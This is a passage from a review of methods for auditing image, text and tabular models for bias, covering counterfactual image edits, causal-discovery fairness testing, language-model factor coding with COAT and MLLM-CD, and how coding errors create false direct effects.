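A network can have perfect causal consistency because it has accurately learned a prejudice. For example, managers might label 60 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women in a set of photographs as "looks competent", although the two groups are equally good at their jobs. Gender then influences the label through the managers' judgement. A network would score as consistent if its representations of gender and competence reproduced this relation, and as inconsistent if it had learned to predict competence without regard to gender.

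For gender and facial hair, the same drop in consistency would probably mean that the network was bad at recognising beards. The score therefore cannot measure fairness until someone decides whether the relation between the labels is acceptable. Even then, two variables are too few to separate a direct effect from an indirect one.

Wang and Boddeti do not claim that consistency measures fairness. They labelled the CASIA-WebFace photographs by gender, but their experiments used room colours, foreheads, mouths, smiles and eyes, so they did not test the influence of a protected attribute.

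### Breaking the link between smiling and gender

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), a later study from the same university, tests whether the representation of one label still carries information about another after the link between the labels is removed. It does not address causal direction.

They again chose CelebA photographs whose labels matched a table. For the first sample, the program set whether the person was smiling, then drew gender with a probability that depended on smiling. For the second, it drew gender independently of smiling. They call this an intervention on gender, although the program selected different photographs rather than altering any faces. They trained networks on mixtures of the two samples. A good smile detector should do equally well on both samples, because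 a smile looks the same whether or not smiling is associated with gender in the sample.

Ordinary training produced detectors that did worse on the second sample. Accuracy fell more when the representations of smiling and gender remained more strongly dependent (correlation 0.86). Heat maps of some smiling people the detector missed highlighted hair and hats, which may be associated with gender. This happened even though half of the training images came from the sample in which smiling and gender were unrelated.

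Sreekumar and Boddeti's training method, RepLIn, penalises any dependence between the two representations on the second sample. It reduced the relative loss of accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points, and its heat maps for the same people highlighted the lips. The researchers chose photographs that RepLIn classified correctly and the ordinary detector did not, so the maps illustrate the difference but do not show how common it is.

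Dependence between representations does not prove that it harms predictions. In a simulation with many networks, Sreekumar and Boddeti found that every large loss of accuracy came with strong dependence, but some networks with strong dependence lost little or no accuracy. The X-ray studies similarly found that a network can retain information about race without using it for a diagnosis.

An auditor could use the second kind of sample without adopting RepLIn or running a discovery algorithm. They would collect equal numbers of smiling men, smiling women, unsmiling men and unsmiling women, and compare the detector's mistakes across the four groups. If it missed many more smiles among men, something associated with gender would be affecting its predictions. The auditor could not tell what, because the men and women would still differ in hair, clothing and many other ways. To separate these influences,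 the auditor would have to change one feature of an image and leave the rest alone, as some researchers have done with synthetic faces.

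## Changing the input and watching the model: the experimental alternative

An auditor who can send inputs to a model can experiment on it instead of inferring causes from records. For example, the auditor can change the skin tone in a photograph, leave everything else alone and compare the two outputs. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, any difference must come from the edit and not from a hidden common cause, but it is hard to know exactly what the edit changed.

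### A thermometer in a dark-skinned hand

In April 2020 AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, tested Google's image-labelling service, Google Vision. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (2020), the service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". This comparison is weak evidence, because two photographs of different people differ in many ways. In a stronger test using one photograph, AlgorithmWatch put a light overlay on the dark-skinned hand, and the label changed from "gun" to "tool", as Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

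The test is also evidence against a common defence. In *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, Kayser-Bril quotes a supplier of police video software arguing that its program could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable. Nobody had programmed Google Vision to use skin tone either, but changing the colour of the hand changed the label.

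A single hand can't show how often this happens. Google apologised, but said that objects mislabelled as firearms "existed across a range of skin tones". This is compatible with the overlay result, because the mistake could occur with every skin tone and still be more common with dark skin. An overlay also changes the brightness of the hand and its contrast with the thermometer. A fuller test would use many hands and add overlays to the background to see whether any change in brightness has the same effect.

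The test also did not show why the service made the mistake. Kayser-Bril suggests several possible reasons, including too few Black people in the training images and prejudiced annotators, and notes that only an independent audit could identify the cause. Google changed the system within days and later returned the label "gun" only when the software's confidence score was high. This would reduce the number of false "gun" labels even if the software still responded to skin colour.

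### Faces made to order

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger experiment, on two networks that classify faces as male or female. Instead of editing photographs, the researchers generated faces in matched sets:

1. They used StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic face.
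2. Crowd workers rated a sample of generated faces for age, skin colour, hair length and other attributes. A linear model learned to predict each rating from the code, which gave a direction in which to move the code to change that attribute.
3. The researchers adjusted the directions so that a step along one would leave the linear predictions for the other attributes unchanged.
4. From each of 1,000 starting points they produced eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
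5. Crowd workers rated all 8,000 faces, and the analysis used these ratings in place of the intended attributes. For example, the workers saw one face designed to look female as male.
6. The researchers ran the classifiers on the faces and compared error rates. They also fitted a logistic regression that predicted errors from all the rated attributes together.

They discarded unrealistic or ambiguous faces, as well as those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335.

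For comparison, they ran the same two research classifiers on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of members of parliament. An earlier study had used it to show that commercial classifiers made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on anyone else, and the research classifiers showed the same pattern. On the generated faces, however, skin colour had no consistent effect. The classifiers made more mistakes on women with shorter hair, whatever their skin colour. Hardly any light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so comparing women by skin colour also meant comparing them by hair length.

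A hypothetical example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20 percent of short-haired women and 5 percent of long-haired women, and does not use skin colour. If 60 percent of the dark-skinned women and 10 percent of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rates are 14 and 6.5 percent. The rate for dark-skinned women is more than twice as high, but lightening their skin in the images would not reduce it. The experiment measures the direct effect of skin colour with hair length held fixed, while comparing the portraits measures the raw gap.

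The two results also suggest different remedies. Based on the portraits, one would add dark-skinned women to the training data, but Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

They also list age, facial hair and makeup among the attributes that affect errors, but the evidence for these is weaker. They deliberately varied only skin, hair length and gender within each set of eight faces. Beards and makeup varied because the starting faces differed and because the edits had side effects, so this part of the analysis is closer to an observational study.

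Some side effects could also distort the main result. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may explain why the classifiers performed well on long-haired men. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. The regression could adjust for beards because the workers had rated them, but nobody had rated earrings. If earrings helped the classifiers to recognise dark-skinned women, the earrings could have hidden a real effect of skin colour. The experiment did not include the commercial classifiers, so it cannot rule out that they respond to skin colour.

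### Correlations inside the generator

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, had already explained where such side effects come from. They trained a smile detector and a face generator on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs used in the previous section. To find the direction for an attribute such as heavy makeup, they compared the latent codes of 800 images with the attribute and 800 without it. They then measured the detector's sensitivity to the attribute:

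Sensitivity = average of f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

Here z is a latent code, d is the step that adds the attribute, G is the generator and f is the detector's score for smiling. Adding makeup or making a face look younger changed whether the detector classified some faces as smiling, although the mouth looked almost the same.

A large sensitivity may mean that the detector responds to makeup, or that it responds to something else the edit changed. The makeup edit often changed people's hair as well, and edits of this kind sometimes added or removed a beard.

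Denton and colleagues warn that the latent space "contains no model of causation". The generator has learned that grey hair goes with age and that certain hairstyles go with makeup, so an edit to age or makeup tends to change the hair too. A counterfactual in the sense of Kusner and colleagues would include the grey hair, because ageing causes it, but leave the hairstyle alone, because makeup doesn't affect it. The generator has no basis for making this distinction. Making the directions independent of each other, as in the 2020 experiment, doesn't solve this, because it is meant to prevent both changes.

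Denton and colleagues decided not to edit the label "Male" because the edit would have altered a bundle of features that happen to distinguish male from female celebrities, and they did not want to present that bundle as gender. They recommend editing only observable features, such as a beard. This largely avoids the objection that race and gender cannot be switched while the rest of a person stays the same, but an auditor can then report only that the detector responds to beards, and must argue separately that this harms men.

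### Editing real photographs

Auditors no longer need to generate faces, because newer image editors can follow written instructions to change a real photograph. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an editor called InstructPix2Pix to change the apparent sex of people in two standard collections, CelebA and LFW. Five annotators checked whether features such as the jawline and facial hair had changed correctly and the rest of the face had stayed the same. Only 230 of 720 CelebA edits and 144 of 632 LFW edits passed. Five other annotators then checked the images that passed and agreed that the sex had changed in 97 and 99 percent, respectively.

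The filter makes the edits more trustworthy, but it may make the sample less representative. It excludes people whose faces are hard to edit convincingly, and a classifier may treat them differently from the people who remain.

Jung and colleagues used the edits to test classifiers that detect blond hair (CelebA) or smiling (LFW). They compared ordinary training with two methods meant to keep predictions the same when a person's sex changes. The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed after the edit, and the largest gap in prediction rates between men and women with the same true label, in percentage points.

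| Training method | CelebA: changed | CelebA: gap | LFW: changed | LFW: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3 | 47.1 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Edited images added | 4.7 | 44.7 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Penalty for differing predictions | 2.5 | 51.0 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

The penalty removed about three quarters of the changes on CelebA and about half on LFW, but did not reduce the gap between men and women. The gap grew by one to four points, which may not mean much.

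Jung and colleagues explain this with a feature such as hair length, which is associated with sex but, in their view, not caused by it. The edits don't change hair length, so a classifier can learn to ignore jaws and beards but still rely on hair, which lets it pass the editing test while treating men and women differently. They prove that if a classifier passes the test, the remaining gap cannot exceed a limit set by how much its predictions depend on such features.

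Their explanation shows that the instructions for an edit contain causal assumptions. Social expectations about gender influence hair length, even though biology does not determine it. An auditor who regards hair length as an effect of gender should change it along with the face, and may get a different result from the same classifier.

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to general-purpose models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They started with eight photographs of people in each of six occupations and used a newer editor, Nano Banana Pro, to make ten versions of each photograph, covering five racial groups and two genders. Clothes, pose and background stayed the same. The intended race and gender were both recognisable in 97.9 percent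 of the 480 images.

In one task, the researchers gave a model two versions of the same photograph and asked who appeared to earn more. They showed each pair in both orders and kept only consistent answers. They discarded 19 percent of comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and often ranked Black women last. When asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching, they tended to choose women. In another task, a model recommended a salary after reading a short biography, and changing only the face could change the amount.

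Chen and colleagues also compared their results for Gemini with results from ordinary photographs, in which clothes and backgrounds vary. They scored how far each group's answers differed from the overall pattern. For questions about salary, the score for men fell from 11.7 with ordinary photographs to 4.7 with edited ones, and the score for Middle Eastern people fell from 25.8 to 2.1. For questions about education, however, the scores for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people were higher with the edited photographs. Clothes and backgrounds may therefore hide a disparity as well as create one, although the two sets of photographs also differ in other ways.

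The researchers caution that their results are not a strict causal decomposition. An edit can slightly alter a person's expression, apparent age or collar. Keeping the clothes and body fixed can also make the face and body seem to be of different genders, and a model might respond to that mismatch.

### Consented photographs with detailed labels

Better photographs can make observational comparisons more informative. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants consented to this use, were paid, and reported their own pronouns and ancestry. The labels also cover details such as hairstyle, headwear, lighting and which parts of the body are visible.

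These labels help explain differences that would otherwise look like responses to gender or skin colour. The face detector RetinaFace was less accurate for people who use "he", partly because more of them were bald. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin in FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin in FACET, an older collection. Xiang and colleagues found that one detector made more mistakes when parts of the body were hidden. Among images in which most of the body was visible, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. But this smaller sample makes a real difference harder to detect, so the result doesn't prove that skin tone has no effect.

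Consented photographs can also be used in experiments. Xiang and colleagues masked the person in each image and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify the scene as indoors or outdoors. Masking doesn't require an image generator or a theory of what race looks like. It made CLIP more accurate for indoor scenes and less accurate for outdoor ones, which suggests that CLIP associated the presence of a person with being outdoors. The effect was especially strong for people of African ancestry.

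Such collections are expensive. FHIBE's images cost nearly $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. An auditor with a smaller budget might use FHIBE's labels to find likely causes of errors and then test only those causes by editing images.

### A causal graph that chooses the experiments

Editing a table seems easier than editing an image of a face, because the auditor can change one entry and leave the others exactly as they were. But there are too many possible records to test them all. One census dataset allows 4.13 × 10^15 combinations of its 19 features. Testing programs therefore generate records and search for pairs that differ only in the protected attribute but receive different predictions, which software engineers call fairness bugs.

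Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, use causal discovery to guide the search. Their method, CausalFT, works with existing testing programs:

1. It runs LiNGAM on the training data and lists the features that have an arrow from the protected attribute and lie on a path to the outcome.
2. It scores these features by the strength of the arrow and by estimated effects on the outcome, and selects the highest. In data on law students, for example, it pairs race with the score on the law school admission test.
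3. During the search, the two records in a pair may differ in both the protected attribute and the selected feature. The program keeps these two fixed while it changes the other features.
4. At the end, it looks for real records that differ from the invented ones only in the protected attribute. A pair counts as a bug only if the model's predictions for the two records differ.

Du and Chen tested CausalFT on eight datasets, with four types of model, six testing programs and three measures of success. It improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, or 93 percent. In one test on Dutch census data, the number of invented records that revealed gender bias rose from 3,020 to 3,440 out of 10,000.

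They also compared CausalFT with a method that selects the extra feature by correlation. In a third of the comparisons, both methods selected the same feature, so the results were identical. In the remaining 864, CausalFT did better in 831. This suggests that the graph contributes something that simple correlation does not, though they tested only one way of ranking correlations.

The graph doesn't have to be correct for this to work. Du and Chen report that LiNGAM's graphs changed less between bootstrap samples than those of PC or GES, but a stable graph can still be wrong. Their graph of the Adult data has a path from age to gender through marital status, which is impossible. They also coded categories as numbers so that they could use LiNGAM, which was designed for continuous variables. A wrong arrow would be a serious mistake in an audit that reported the graph as its finding, but here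 it wastes some of the search, because whether a pair counts as a bug depends on the model's predictions.

### What each method can establish

A fairness bug found by changing an entry in a table is evidence only of a direct effect. If a model doesn't use sex as an input, changing the entry for sex can't change the prediction, so the test will find no bugs. Valério and colleagues still found discrimination in such models. They used causal graphs produced by discovery to change people's other features along with their sex, then checked how the models' predictions changed.

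Changing one entry can also create an impossible person. In the Adult data, CausalFT pairs gender with a person's role in the household, which can be "husband" or "wife". If two records differ only in gender and both list the role as "husband", one describes a female husband. A model has probably never been trained on such a record, so its prediction may be erratic and has little bearing on how the model treats real women. Du and Chen check that most invented values are realistic, but deliberately place no such limits on the protected attribute.

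Nobody knows how to edit a chest X-ray to change the patient's apparent race, because the features that reveal race are unknown. A generator trained to make this change would alter whatever differed between the groups in its training data, perhaps including breathing tubes and the patient's position. An auditor could still erase a tube or a scanner mark and see whether the model's diagnosis changed, which FCI left open in the pneumonia study. Running FCI on labelled features and predictions could help the auditor choose which edits to try first.

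Experiments also require access to the model. Outsiders could not send invented defendants to COMPAS and had to work from the scores it had already given to real people. Even a public service can change before anyone repeats a test, as Google's did. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided commercial systems partly for this reason. An auditor who has only a log of past decisions must use observational methods, including causal discovery, and accept their assumptions.

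An experiment on a model can't explain the society in which people use it. Editing applications may show that a hiring model favors applicants without career breaks, but it can't show whether women have more breaks because of childcare, dismissal or illness, since that depends on what happened before they applied. The reason for the breaks affects whether favoring applicants without them is unfair and what an employer should do about it.

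## Free text and unlabelled images: when the variables must be invented first

Many decisions about people begin with a document, such as an application letter, a caseworker's notes, or a patient's history read next to a scan. An auditor who has only the letters and the resulting decisions can't run PC or FCI on them, because these algorithms need a table of variables. Someone must first decide which properties of the letters to treat as variables, then record their values for every letter. Radiologists and crowd workers supplied such labels in the image audits described earlier, while newer systems use a language model for this work.

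### Proposing factors and testing them

*Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced COAT, short for "causal representation assistant". COAT needs a target variable, such as a customer's rating of an apple, and a text for each case, such as the customer's review. A language model suggests variables and codes each text for them, but it does not draw the causal graph.

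COAT looks for the target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting the target. In a causal graph, the blanket consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The procedure has five steps:

1. The language model reads a few texts, grouped by the value of the target, and proposes factors that might distinguish the groups. It also writes a coding rule for each factor. Sweetness, for example, is 1 if the reviewer praises it, −1 if the reviewer is disappointed by it and 0 if the review does not mention it.
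2. A second language model applies the rules to every text, which produces a table.
3. Independence tests check whether each new factor carries information about the target beyond the factors already kept. COAT drops those that don't.
4. The program groups texts that have similar values of the kept factors and finds the group in which the target is still hardest to predict. The first model then reads examples from this group and proposes more factors.
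5. When the blanket stops changing, or after a set number of rounds, FCI draws a graph of the factors and the target.

The fourth step is the main novelty. If reviews that praise both taste and size still have a mix of high and low ratings, they are a good place to look for a missing factor.

Liu and colleagues prove that the search works quickly under certain assumptions. Let p be the chance that a round produces a useful factor, and let C be the smallest share of the remaining information about the target that a useful factor captures. After t rounds, a typical run leaves at most about (1 − C)^(pt) of the information unexplained. With p = 0.5 and C = 0.3, ten rounds would leave at most about 17 percent. The guarantee covers only prediction, so the factors may not deserve the names the language model gave them. It also relies on the strong assumption that the coding preserves every independence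 between the true factors.

### Apples and emails

The main test used 200 reviews of imaginary apples. Liu and colleagues generated the apples' attributes from a known causal graph, and GPT-4 turned them into reviews. Five attributes formed the Markov blanket of the score. A sixth, juiciness, was associated with the score but was outside the blanket. The table gives average results when GPT-4 also proposed the factors.

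| Method | Correct factors found (of 5) | Juiciness wrongly included | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask without showing reviews | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| One round with reviews | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| One round, reasoning step by step | 4.33 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| COAT | 4.00 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

COAT scored almost the same overall as a single prompt with step-by-step reasoning. It found slightly fewer correct factors but was better at excluding juiciness, which the independence tests are meant to do. The tests made a larger difference to the graph. With each of ten language models, COAT's graph was more accurate than one built by asking the same model about every pair of factors. F1 ranged from 0.68 to 0.97 for COAT and from 0.42 to 0.65 for the pairwise questions, which produced many false arrows.

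In a 2026 extension, Liu and colleagues tested cases where the truth contradicts common sense. In one graph, an apple's market potential affects its score, but the language models tended to assume that the score affects market potential. GPT-4.1-mini got none of the marks on this arrow right when it read the reviews and worked out the direction by itself, but got 60 percent right with COAT. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 10 to 90 percent, and GLM-4-Plus from 60 to 70. This resembles the test suggested earlier, in which two firms record the same variables but only one discriminates. The results are encouraging evidence that data can correct a language model's expectations, though its expectations about women's pay may be harder to correct.

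The extension also used data from two randomised marketing trials, so the true effects were known. The researchers worked with confounded versions of the data and gave each customer an artificial social media post. COAT had to find suitable variables in the posts and adjust for them. In the first trial, emails raised visits to a website by 6.09 percentage points, and COAT's estimates with three language models were 4.79, 5.70 and 5.92. In the second, text messages raised purchases by 3.32 points, and the estimates were between 2.39 and 3.16. When GLM-4-Plus chose the variables for the second trial without any independence tests, the estimate was 73 points.

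The confounder in the first trial was whether someone was a new customer. GLM-4-Plus did not propose that variable but proposed related ones, such as how often people shopped and how much they spent. Adjusting for these stand-ins worked well here, but an auditor who wanted to know why customers visited the site would still get a different explanation from the one the researchers had built in.

### Images with text, and patients who never existed

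Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models*, extended the idea to cases that combine an image with text. They found that, with a language model that can also read images, COAT identified only the most obvious factors and left many arrows without a direction. Their system, MLLM-CD, makes two changes.

The first is to choose examples that contrast strongly. The program finds the pairs of texts and the pairs of images that differ most. It also matches the text of one case with an image from another that seems to contradict the text. The language model's explanations of these differences become candidate factors.

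The second change is to invent data. When FCI cannot orient an arrow, the language model generates a case in which one factor has the opposite value and predicts how the other factors would respond. It rewrites the text, and an image generator alters the picture if necessary. The program discards invented cases that differ too much from the original, or that change too many factors which should stay the same according to the current graph. It adds the rest to the data and runs the whole procedure again.

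Li and colleagues tested MLLM-CD on 200 artificial apples with nine variables, and on 60 real lung cancer cases with five: gender, age, smoking, a visible lesion and the diagnosis. The table shows averages over four language models.

| Method | Apples: factors found | Apples: F1 for connections | Lung cancer: factors found | Lung cancer: F1 for connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 50% | 0.46 | 60% | 0.59 |
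| COAT | 39% | 0.29 | 45% | 0.32 |
| MLLM-CD | 86% | 0.57 | 93% | 0.68 |

The contrasting examples clearly helped to find factors. The improvement in the graphs is harder to interpret, because much of it came from the invented cases. With Gemini 2.0, removing them reduced the F1 for connections from 0.60 to 0.52 on the apples and by more than half, from 0.87 to 0.38, on the lung cancer cases. The reference graph for lung cancer came from the medical literature, which was probably in the language models' training data, so the invented patients may reflect that literature rather than anything about the 60 real patients.

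A fairness audit could not use such data as evidence. Suppose an employer interviews 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, but the language model tends to predict that employers favour men. It generates male copies of 20 rejected women and records them as interviewed, then generates female copies of 20 interviewed men and records them as rejected. The data now show interviews for 58 percent of 120 men and 42 percent of 120 women. A standard test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.01, although the employer interviewed both groups at the same rate. MLLM-CD's filters might remove some of these copies, but MLLM-CD specifically prompts the model to generate scenarios that support reasonable causal relationships.

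Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report a fairness audit. Gender and age appear in the lung cancer data, but only as possible causes of the diagnosis.

A simpler use of language models is to collect the causes that documents mention. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2024) does this with news articles. Its system draws an arrow wherever a language model finds that an article describes one event as causing another, and it does not test the arrow against other cases. If a rejection letter gives a lack of experience as the reason, such a system would draw an arrow from experience to rejection. That arrow would record only the employer's stated reason, and audits are needed partly because stated reasons may be false.

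### Can a network find the variables by itself?

Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover the underlying factors, and the causal relations among them, by training a network directly on images or other raw data, without a language model. They hope each number in the network's representation will correspond to a single factor, a property called disentanglement.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that observations alone can't guarantee this. A simple case shows why. Suppose photographs of faces vary in two independent ways, age and smiling, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other quantities:

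Blend = (Age + Smiling)/√2

Contrast = (Age − Smiling)/√2

Blend and contrast are also independent and follow the same two bell curves. A program that draws values for them, converts these back into age and smiling, and then makes a photograph will produce the same mixture of photographs. An algorithm given only the photographs cannot determine which pair of factors is the real one. If it learns blend and contrast, changing either one alters both the person's age and their smile, so an auditor could not use these factors to test for age discrimination.

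The theorem covers all continuous distributions of two or more independent factors and shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), even unlimited data would not help. The commentary also notes that the theorem applies to arbitrary data, whereas real images may have a structure that favours the right answer. An algorithm can exploit this structure only if its built-in assumptions match it.

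In practice, Locatello and colleagues had little success finding suitable preferences. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not reliably pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

Interventions can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the auditor obtains a second set of photographs in which people are one unit older on average but smile just as much. Only one factor has shifted if the photographs are described by age and smiling, but both factors have shifted by 0.71 if they are described by blend and contrast. An algorithm that assumes the change affected a single factor will therefore choose age and smiling. Some methods require a separate dataset like this for every factor. Auditors rarely have them, because data from two hospitals or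 two years of applications usually differ in many ways at once.

Other methods use different extra information. If a camera and a light meter record the same scene, an algorithm can look for the factors that affect both, though it may be unable to separate those factors from one another. Time series can also help if someone has recorded which factor an intervention changed at each step.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested one method of each kind on a physical device in which a coloured lamp shines through two rotating polarising filters towards a camera, with sensors along the way. The true causes of each image are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The researchers knew all five because they had set them.

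None of the methods consistently recovered the five causes:

- The method based on interventions received 60,000 images, including a set for an intervention on each cause. The average correlation between its factors and the true ones was 0.29, and it produced very different graphs in five runs. On simulated images without the camera's noise, the correlation was 0.89.
- The method that compares several recordings found the colours but not the filter angles, even though one of the recordings was an almost perfect measurement of an angle.
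- The method for time series failed on both the real and the simulated data.

The images did contain the necessary information, because an ordinary network trained with the correct answers could reliably predict all five settings. Gamella and colleagues note that success on their device would not have guaranteed success elsewhere, but a method that fails on it will probably fail on more complicated systems. Photographs of people are far more complicated. For now, an auditor will probably learn more from variables someone has defined in words and checked by hand than from factors a network has found unaided.

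### A coder who is right nine times out of ten

When a variable is defined in words, its column in the table records a coder's judgement of the trait rather than the trait itself. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis* (2025) similarly treats the representations a network learns as measurements of hidden causes, and judges them by their usefulness for a particular causal question. When the question is about direct discrimination, even a fairly accurate measurement can be misleading.

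Suppose an employer reads applicants' letters to decide whom to interview. In group A, 80 percent of applicants have relevant experience, compared with 20 percent in group B. The employer interviews 90 percent of applicants with experience and 10 percent of those without, regardless of group, so there is no direct discrimination. A language model then codes each letter for experience, with the same 10 percent error rate for everyone.

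Consider 100 applicants from each group, where 90% of experienced people and 10% of inexperienced people get an interview. In group A, the model correctly codes 72 of the 80 experienced people as experienced and wrongly adds 2 of the other 20. Of these 74 people, 65 get an interview (0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 2), a rate of 87.8%. In group B, it correctly codes 18 of the 20 experienced people and wrongly adds 8 of the other 80. Of these 26 people, 17 get an interview, a rate of 65.4%. The two groups therefore seem to receive different treatment even when their coded experience is the same. Among people coded as inexperienced, the gap is also 22 points.

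An audit based on the coded column would therefore report a direct effect of 22 points, nearly half of the total 48-point gap. Neither a larger sample nor FCI would remove this effect, because group membership does affect the decision through a route that bypasses the coded column.

The size of the false effect depends on the error rate:

| Coding errors | Interview rate, group A coded as experienced | Interview rate, group B coded as experienced | False direct effect |
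|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Coding errors can also hide discrimination. In this example, they make the employer seem to favour the group with more experience. If an employer discriminated against that group, this apparent favouritism might cancel out the effect of the discrimination in the results.

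COAT's assumption about coding fails here, because group and decision are independent given true experience but not given coded experience. Liu and colleagues tested whether the coding errors in the apple reviews were related to the factors and concluded that they were not. For GPT-3.5, however, one of the tests gave a p-value of 0.03, which would normally count as evidence of a relation. Even passing the tests would not rule out a false effect, since the errors in the interview example occur at the same rate for everyone and still create one.

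An auditor can correct the problem by having people carefully check a sample of the letters to measure the error rate. In group B, the model coded 26 percent of applicants as experienced. If s is the true share, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.26, so s = 0.20. A similar calculation gives a, the share who were both experienced and interviewed. In this group, 26 percent got an interview, and 17 percent got one and were coded as experienced, so 0.9a + 0.1(0.26 − a) = 0.17 and a = 0.18. The interview rate for experienced people is therefore 0.18/0.20 = 0.9, the same as in group A, and the false effect disappears.

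The correction requires separate error rates for each group, because a language model may misread letters in an unfamiliar dialect more often. It also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the decision, which may not hold if the coder knows the decision. In MLLM-CD, for example, the instructions for coding a case include its score. A coder who sees that an applicant was rejected may record less experience from the same letter. In the extreme case, coded experience would duplicate the decision, and comparing people with the same code would conceal any discrimination.

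If nobody can check the letters reliably, the auditor might use other evidence about the same trait. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) models a biased measurement together with other measurements that depend on the true quantity but not on the source of the bias. For a job application, one such measurement might be a skills test marked by someone who knew neither the applicant's group nor the employer's decision.

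### Accurate columns with different verdicts

Even with perfect coding, the auditor would still have to choose definitions. Suppose every applicant has experience, but 80 percent of the men gained it in paid work, compared with 50 percent of the women, and the rest gained it in voluntary work. The employer interviews 70 percent of those with paid experience and 30 percent of those with voluntary experience, so 62 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women get interviews.

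If the column records any experience, men and women with the same value differ by 12 points, and the audit reports a direct effect of sex. If it records only paid experience, men and women with the same value do not differ, and the whole effect is indirect. Both columns are accurate. The choice between them is partly a judgement about whether an employer may value paid work more highly than unpaid work, which neither a language model nor an independence test can settle.

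Some factors are defined in a way that nearly restates the outcome. Liu and colleagues used COAT on 60 brain scans, divided equally between two types of tumour and no tumour. One of the two factors that remained in the final graph was contrast enhancement. It was coded 1 for enhancement typical of the first type, −1 for enhancement typical of the second, and 0 for no abnormal enhancement or no mass. Applying this rule comes close to making the diagnosis, so the factor was almost certain to be associated with it. A factor such as "writes like a strong candidate" would have the same fault in a hiring audit.

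COAT's rules also give the value 0 to anything a text doesn't mention. That may be harmless in a review of an apple, but an applicant who doesn't mention a career break may have had one. If women are more likely to mention their breaks, the career-break column measures willingness to disclose a break as well as time away from work.

Besides the trait of interest, texts also differ in length, dialect and tone. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) applies the lesson of Locatello and colleagues to social research that measures concepts from text. It argues that researchers must model these nuisance factors and neutralise their influence, because a general-purpose numerical summary of a text will not by itself separate them from the concept. In a hiring audit, a column for "confidence" might partly record whether the applicant is a native speaker.

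Auditors can at least find out how much their conclusions depend on such choices. Several people or language models could write coding rules independently, without seeing the decisions, and the auditor could report whether the verdict holds under each set of rules. The auditor could also use half of the letters to propose factors and the other half to test them, so that a chance pattern doesn't both suggest a factor and confirm it. Liu and colleagues estimate that coding 1,000 texts of about 1,000 tokens each for one factor would cost 15 cents with GPT-4o-mini. At that price, five sets of 20 factors would cost $15, though checking the codes by hand would cost far more.

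### What an audit of this kind can support

With written definitions and a hand-checked sample, an audit of free text or unlabelled images can establish:

- how often the coder is wrong, and whether the error rate differs between groups;
- whether the documents of two groups differ in a feature, as defined;
- whether the measured features account for the gap in decisions, after correction for coding errors.

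It can suggest:

- which features of the documents influence the decision, and therefore which ones to edit in an experiment if the auditor has access to the model;
- that something important is missing from the list of features, because FCI draws a double-headed arrow or a group of similar cases remains hard to predict;
- a direct effect of the protected attribute, if the gap persists under several reasonable sets of definitions.

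It cannot show:

- that the decision-maker responded to a feature itself and not to something else that tends to appear in the same documents;
- that discrimination is direct, or absent, when nobody knows how accurate the coding is;
- the influence of facts that the documents neither state nor reveal;
- that a causal relation exists in these cases, if the evidence for it comes from examples that a language model invented;
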